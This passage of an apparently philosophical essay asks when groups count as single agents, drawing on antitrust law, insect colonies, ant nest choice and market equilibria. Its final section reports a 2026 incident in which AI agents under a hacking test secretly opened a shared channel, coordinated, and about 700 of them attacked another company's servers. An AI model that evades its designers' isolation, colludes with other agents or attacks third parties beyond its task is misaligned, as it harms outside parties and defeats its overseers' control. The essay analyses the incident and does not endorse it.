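A system may draw its own boundary. Abel and colleagues take their account largely from Xabier Barandiaran and others in a tradition called enactivism. Fourie reports that enactivists require an agent to define its own boundaries instead of having an observer define them. They have living things in mind, but companies do something similar when they hire staff, issue door passes and take people who resign off the payroll. An observer who draws the line elsewhere ignores the one that the company's own behaviour maintains. This doesn't settle every case, because a restaurant chain may treat its franchise holders as insiders when it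 plans its advertising and as outsiders when one of them can't pay a debt.

### One competitor or thirty-two?

Courts sometimes have to decide how many actors there are, and they can't answer that the number depends on the observer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a United States competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Such an agreement requires at least two actors, so a defendant can avoid liability under Section 1 by showing that there was only one.

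The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) reviews how the Court has decided whether companies count as one actor or several in antitrust cases. In *Copperweld* (1984), it held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other because, although legally separate, they have a single centre of decision-making and a complete unity of interest. In *Sealy* (1967), a group of mattress manufacturers controlled one company, which licensed a trademark to them and assigned each a territory. The Court treated this as several manufacturers acting together, even though they acted through a single company.

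The football case was about licences to make caps. In 1963 the league's teams formed a company to license their names and logos, and in 2000 the company gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive licence to make headwear for all 32 teams. American Needle, which lost its own licence as a result, sued. The league replied that it was a single enterprise in licensing, and two lower courts agreed. One of the courts pointed out that no team can produce a football game alone.

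The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Each team owned its own trademarks and could have licensed them separately, and the teams competed for fans, players and managers. The teams needed one another, but that didn't make them one actor. A nut is no use without a bolt, but an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers is still one between separate businesses. The Court decided only that the teams were separate enough for the law to apply, and left open whether the licence was illegal.

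The Court added that it was asking whether the agreement joined independent decision-makers who might otherwise have competed, not whether the teams seemed like one firm or many "in any metaphysical sense".

### The question and the answer

That remark helps to separate two claims that the sceptic's argument conflates. The first is that the question depends on the asker's purpose. The Sherman Act protects competition, so a court applying it asks who could have competed. Someone predicting next season's fixtures would ask a different question about the same league, and might reasonably treat it as one agent.

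The football case doesn't support the other claim, that the answer depends on a purpose even after we have fixed the question. The league had good reason to want to be a single actor, but that didn't change who owned the trademarks. If one owner had bought all 32 teams, the answer might well have been different. The lower courts' disagreement also doesn't show that there was no right answer, since judges can make mistakes about how a business works.

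The sceptic needs the second claim but mostly has evidence for the first. In the causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed in 2026, the modeller similarly chooses the variables and interventions, but not whether the one-agent model then predicts correctly.

An observer's purpose can still matter, less obviously, in how many errors the observer will accept. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and allows for this when choosing odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer mistakes but works much harder. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong.

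Likewise, an investor might model a company as one agent that wants profit, and mispredict the company's behaviour in one quarter out of five. A union negotiator might model the board, the factory and the sales department as three agents, and predict it more accurately but with much more effort. They needn't disagree, because a company and its departments can all be agents. They may disagree about whether the investor's model is good enough, which depends on which errors each can tolerate. But once they agree on an acceptable error rate, the company's behaviour determines whether the model meets it.

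## Insect colonies, markets and a self-organised group of AI agents

Companies and courts meet most of the criteria for being an agent because people set them up to act as units. The criteria give much more conflicting results for groups that nobody designed to be one agent. An insect colony, a market and a group of AI agents that organised itself in 2026 each meet some of the criteria, but not the same ones.

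### Cooperation and conflict in a colony

Biologists have long called some insect colonies superorganisms. Twyman and Gardner (2026) recount in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* that William Morton Wheeler used the word in 1911 for colonies with distinct castes, such as a queen that breeds and workers that don't. Later writers extended it to any group in which competition with other groups outweighs competition among its own members.

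In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism as a group of living units that cooperate a great deal and have almost no conflict. This test applies equally to colonies and to ordinary animals. The units need not be close relatives or even belong to the same species. They also need not touch one another, so a bee two kilometres from the hive can still be part of the same organism as the rest of its colony.

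Cooperation and conflict are separate scales, and Queller and Strassmann graph them that way in *What is an organism?*. The dentist, the goalkeeper and the piano tuner have no conflict, but they don't cooperate either. Paper wasps that share a nest score high on both scales, because they raise the young together and fight over who breeds. Only a group with high cooperation and low conflict counts as an organism.

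This test also shows that dependence criteria can miss conflict. A malaria parasite and its host affect each other in many ways, so a measure of dependence might well put them inside one boundary. But each is adapted to thwart much of what the other does, as Queller and Strassmann point out in *Problems of multi-species organisms* (2016). They count a honeybee colony as an organism, but not an animal together with the microbes in its gut.

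### When evolution makes a group a maximiser

Biologists often predict an animal's traits by asking which would best spread its genes. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen ask when it is legitimate to do the same for a group. They treat the group as an agent whose strategy is its traits and whose goal is to have as many surviving offspring as possible. Then they check whether natural selection changes a population in the way this model implies.

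Their starting point is an equation by George Price, which splits the expected change in how common a gene is into two parts:

change = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + average over groups of Cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i* that carries the gene, and *w*ᵢ is the average number of offspring its members can expect, scaled so that the population average is 1. The symbols *p*ᵢⱼ and *w*ᵢⱼ are the same quantities for a single member *j*. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together. The first term therefore measures selection between groups, and the second selection within them.

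Suppose a gene makes animals share food. Sharing helps everyone in the group, but carriers always have 0.4 fewer offspring than group mates who don't share:

| | Carriers | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 of 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Group 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The group with more sharers does better, so selection between groups raises the frequency of the sharing gene by 5 percentage points. But sharers do worse than non-sharers within each group, which lowers it by 7.5 points. The gene therefore falls from 50 per cent of the population to 47.5 per cent. Anyone who modelled the groups as agents trying to have many offspring would have expected it to spread.

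Gardner and Grafen list six links that should hold if the one-agent model is a sound guide to evolution:

1. If every group is already doing as well as possible, no gene is expected to become more or less common.
2. In that case, no rare new variant can spread either.
3. If all groups fall equally short of the best, no gene is expected to become more or less common.
4. In that case, at least one rare new variant could spread.
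5. If some groups do better than others, genes become more or less common according to how well the groups that carry them do.
6. If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, every group is doing as well as possible.

All six links hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. If members differ genetically but competition within the group is completely suppressed, so that each can expect the same number of offspring, all but the fourth and sixth hold. Those two fail because a better group might need a mixture of genetic types, and a rare mutant can't be sure of ending up with the right partners. If members differ and can compete, none of the six is guaranteed.

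This model doesn't fit Wheeler's colonies well because it doesn't separate queens from workers. Twyman and Gardner address this with a model of colonies in which one queen does all the breeding. All six links hold in their model, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both shape what the colony does. However, the workers' genes can evolve only if the queen is related to the workers, since otherwise she might not pass those genes on. If the queen's genes alone determine what the colony does, the workers are in effect an extension of her body, and the colony resembles a company that is only a front for its owner.

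Such colonies are rare. Twyman and Gardner know of them only in some stingless bees and some ants. If workers lay eggs or several queens breed, all six links fail.

Taken strictly, this standard would exclude almost every colony. Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species is entirely free of competition within groups, but they think the one-agent model is still useful where such competition hardly matters. A more serious limitation is that their result concerns what evolution designs a group to do, and doesn't show that the group represents its surroundings, which List's definition of an agent requires. A clump of genetically identical bacteria could satisfy all six links without having beliefs about anything.

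### Police in the hive

Honeybees are a good test of whether a colony counts as one agent because their workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which can develop only into males. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to identify workers' eggs in colonies with a queen, and estimated that workers laid about 7 per cent of the male eggs. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays eggs. Other workers quickly remove these eggs, so very few workers' sons grow up.

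This looks like a colony enforcing its own policy, but the workers' separate genetic interests could also explain it. We can measure relatedness by the chance that an egg carries a copy of a given gene from the worker who finds it:

- The worker's own son: 1/2.
- The queen's son, who is the worker's brother: 1/4.
- The son of a sister with the same father: 3/8.
- The son of a sister with a different father: 1/8.

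A honeybee queen mates with ten or more males. If ten males father equal shares of the workers, only a tenth of a worker's sisters have the same father as she does. The average for another worker's son is then

0.1 × 3/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.15

This is below a worker's relatedness to a son of the queen, which is 0.25. A worker therefore spreads more of her own genes by removing other workers' eggs and letting the queen's develop. If all the workers had the same father, her relatedness to another worker's son would be 0.375, and on relatedness alone she would do better to leave her sisters' eggs in place.

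*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts this explanation with another, that workers remove eggs because a colony would work less efficiently if many workers laid eggs. Both explanations could be true. However, Gardner and Grafen argue that policing can't have evolved as an adaptation of the colony, because a colony can have adaptations of its own only once something has suppressed the conflict inside it.

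Visscher describes cooperation in the hive as the result of continuing antagonism between its members. A super-agent can therefore depend on its sub-agents obstructing one another. Bourke (2023) argues more generally, in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, that new kinds of individual could evolve stably only if something limited the conflict within them.

Policing doesn't remove every conflict. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) discusses disputes between queens and workers over how many males and females to raise. If the queen has mated once, a worker is three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. A model that treats the colony as one agent might predict its foraging very well but its sex ratio badly.

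Whether a group counts as one agent can also change over time. *Contextual organismality* criticises attempts to give a group one fixed position on the scales of cooperation and conflict, and instead examines what moves it along them. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and fails to raise another, many workers start laying eggs, and the colony becomes much less like one organism.

### Ants choosing a nest

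Evolutionary models treat a colony as an agent over many generations. The biologist Stephen Pratt and colleagues tested whether colonies choose like one agent over a few hours. They studied *Temnothorax* ants, which are a few millimetres long and readily move to a new nest when theirs is damaged. These ants prefer dark cavities with narrow entrances.

Takao Sasaki and Pratt published an experiment in 2011 that offered a choice between a darker nest and one with a better entrance size. They then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. An agent with a single utility function should ignore the decoy, because a worse version of one nest gives it no reason to change its preference between the original two.

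Single ants failed this test because the decoy shifted their choices towards the nest that was plainly better than the decoy, while the choices of whole colonies did not shift. If being one agent means having a single set of preferences, the colony was a better example of one agent than the ants inside it.

The colony probably does better because few of its ants compare the nests. A scout that finds a cavity assesses it and leads other ants there, starting sooner if the cavity is good. Once enough ants are present, they begin carrying the rest of the colony over. The colony compares nests through how quickly each one gathers ants, so most scouts never see both the decoy and the nest it resembles.

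In later experiments by the same research group, colonies had a similar advantage over single ants when there were many options. Single ants chose badly more often when they faced eight nests instead of two, while colonies did equally well with both. But when the task was to tell a darker nest from a brighter one, colonies outperformed single ants only if the difference was small.

These results count against the idea that a colony's goal is only its ants' goals added together, since the colonies were consistent even though individual ants were not. They don't show that colonies have consistent preferences in general. A colony could ignore decoys when choosing nests and still be inconsistent about food.

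The procedure also looks somewhat like a group forming a judgement. Scouts bring information, the number of ants at a nest works like a vote, and the colony acts on the result. But the procedure settles only one question, where to live, and it isn't clear that a colony ever faces the connected questions that lead to the discursive dilemma.

### A market maximises something, for now

Markets seem to be an even clearer case of a group with a single goal. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which all traders buy what they most want from what they can afford, and nothing is left over or in short supply. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that, under standard assumptions, such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. This sum has the same form as the group utility function in Harsanyi's theorem.

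We weight each trader's utility by the inverse of the utility they would gain from an extra coin. A rich trader usually gains less from the coin than a poor one does. With these weights, an extra coin adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it, and no exchange of goods can raise the sum further.

Suppose a farmer has 16 loaves and a fisher has 16 fish. Their utilities are

farmer: 3 ln(loaves) + ln(fish)

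fisher: ln(loaves) + 3 ln(fish)

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra loaf or fish is worth a little less than the one before. With these utilities, the farmer spends three-quarters of their wealth on bread and the fisher spends three-quarters on fish. An extra coin is worth less in proportion to the trader's wealth, so each trader's weight is their share of the total wealth. Now suppose that before trading begins, a court orders the fisher to hand over eight fish to the farmer:

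| | Price of a loaf | Farmer ends up with | Fisher ends up with | Weights (farmer, fisher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the order | 1 fish | 12 loaves, 4 fish | 4 loaves, 12 fish | 1/2, 1/2 |
| With the order | 2 fish | 15 loaves, 10 fish | 1 loaf, 6 fish | 5/6, 1/6 |

An observer who saw only the first row could model the market as one consumer with 16 loaves and 16 fish, who maximises the equally weighted sum. The court's order doesn't change those totals, so the model predicts that a loaf will still be worth one fish. But the price rises to two fish, because the trader who loves bread is now the wealthier one.

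The market had a single objective only while the traders' relative wealth stayed the same. We could repair the model by representing the court's order as a change in the weights, just as the pollution study represented taxes as changes in each country's goals. But then the market's objective changes after every inheritance, tax or bad harvest that makes some traders richer relative to others. A couple's spending has the same problem, since a partner's influence can change with their wages.

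In some cases the one-consumer model would still predict prices correctly. If the farmer and the fisher had the same tastes, for example, the order would change who gets what but not the price of bread.

A market also does nothing to protect its objective, unlike a honeybee colony. When a colony loses many of its foragers, younger workers start foraging early, and the colony goes on collecting food. After the court's order, the traders don't tend to restore the old weights, and each does as well as they can at the new prices.

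Markets constrain their participants. For example, a farmer can't set the price of a loaf alone. But traders don't need a common aim, and a trader who has settled their debts can stop trading without the other's permission.

### Twelve hundred agents and a shared channel

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the incident. Grinbaum (*The Hermon Moment*, 2026) and Simon (*The Crowd in the Machine*, 2026) draw on their findings to ask what sort of group the agents had formed.

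More than fifty agents were using the channel within a few hours, and the agents eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They developed ways to identify themselves, reply to one another and claim shared resources. They also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP for pausing or blocking an action. These conventions mostly spread by imitation, but Simon notes that agents sometimes invented the same one independently. Similar instructions or training could explain that, so some of their agreement may come from what they had in common rather than from their influence on one another.

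Agents also took on different roles. An agent called PHASEONE10841 helped set up the main message board and later passed its accumulated work to a successor, PHASEONE[big], which gave out a large share of the assignments. Agents often delegated parts of their assignments to others. There were several coordinators, and PHASEONE[big] wasn't the main one in the attack. Grinbaum emphasises that the group wasn't a chain of command with one agent at the top.

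Agents came and went, but new ones continued the projects and adopted the existing conventions. In this respect the group was more like a company than a crowd, although it lasted a far shorter time.

The best evidence of a joint commitment concerns an agent called KAM1196A. It had promised to join an experiment that might end its own run but would give the others information. Then it asked for a delay. Another agent reminded it to "please honor commit", and KAM1196A's written reasoning ended with "We'll honor". The reminder resembles Sue's rebuke to Jack in Gilbert's example of walking together.

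A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, as Grinbaum acknowledges, and the agents had learned words like "commit" and "veto" from human writing. The exchange also shows at most a commitment between the agents involved in one experiment, not a joint commitment among all 1,200.

Simon reports that coordination also sometimes broke down into conflict, with agents overwriting one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, about nineteen agents published digital keys so that others could check who had signed a message, but agents did not check them consistently. Some agents left the group, one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and at least one used the veto to stop a peer. Such objections seldom changed what the group did.

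Many of the agents also believed, falsely, that someone would inspect the records of their work to see whether they had solved the task legitimately. The belief spread as they repeated it to one another. This mistake doesn't count against their being one agent, since agents can be wrong. It is less clear that the group itself held the belief, since Quinton's translation of group beliefs into what most members believe seems to be enough here. Nothing in either account resembles the company that buys a safety guard all its workers would reject.

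### Less than a company, more than a crowd

Grinbaum calls the social order that emerged "the Board" and concludes that it amounted to "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The agents' own conventions and commitments became reasons for what they did next, which made the Board more than an aggregate. It was not a full corporate agent because it had no single decision procedure, its membership kept changing, and it had no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible.

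Those reasons aren't equally strong. An ant colony has no institution for taking responsibility either, and the volunteers who repair mountain paths by leaving painted marks have no formal procedure. If they can be agents, the Board could be one too. It matters more whether the Board's members adjusted to one another in ways that served a common goal. Some projects survived after their coordinators disappeared, which suggests that the members did, but the overwriting suggests that they often didn't.

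Simon compares the agents with groups that form in disasters. When people lose their usual means of communication, they gather on whatever channel still works, divide up the tasks and invent rules as they go. During the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, people on Twitter first used competing hashtags, then settled on one. Such groups don't exist before the event, and they dissolve after it. The strangers who rescue a swimmer are a small example.

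Like the rescuers on the beach, the AI agents formed a short-lived group with improvised leadership. The comparison also supports Simon's view that the group is better described as a range of responses than as a single actor. But unlike the rescuers, the AI agents took on one project after another, so they were probably closer than the rescuers to being a group agent.

The investigators analysed the records with AI tools, which they warn may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were. Reporters soon wrote of a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum thinks such stories turn thousands of small interactions into a single protagonist, although the order they describe was real. To find out how far the agents acted as one, researchers would have to rerun the test with changes, such as removing a coordinator or giving half the agents a different task.

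The table applies the main criteria to the three groups. The colony does best on tests of what the whole group achieves and worst on tests of what its members think they are doing. The AI agents come closest to passing the tests that the colony fails. "Uncertain" means the evidence is missing or conflicting.

| Criterion | Insect colony | Competitive market | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
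| Matched promises inside the group | Yes: workers give and respond to signals | Only between buyers and sellers | Yes: agents gave and accepted assignments |
| Membership by role, acceptance or authorisation | No: nobody assigns the roles | No: anyone with goods can trade | Uncertain: there were roles, but no rule about who belonged |
| Joint commitment | No: ants make no agreements | No: traders can leave alone | Uncertain: some agents held others to promises, but perhaps only in small groups |
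| Judgements formed by the group | Uncertain: colonies choose nests, but may face no connected questions | No: it sets prices without judging anything | No: there was no common procedure |
| One set of preferences | Uncertain: colonies ignored decoy nests, but other choices may differ | Only while relative wealth stays the same | Uncertain: no test of consistency |
| Synergy between the parts | Uncertain: no measurement | Uncertain: no measurement | Uncertain: no measurement |
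| One-agent model survives interventions | Partly: good for foraging, poor for sex ratios | Usually not: moving wealth changes prices | Uncertain: projects outlived coordinators, but there was no experiment |
| High cooperation and little conflict | Yes in honeybees, thanks to policing | No: traders compete for the same goods | Uncertain: much cooperation, but also overwriting and refusals |
| Evolution favours what is best for the group | Strictly, only with identical members or one breeding queen; roughly, in honeybees | Does not apply | Does not apply |
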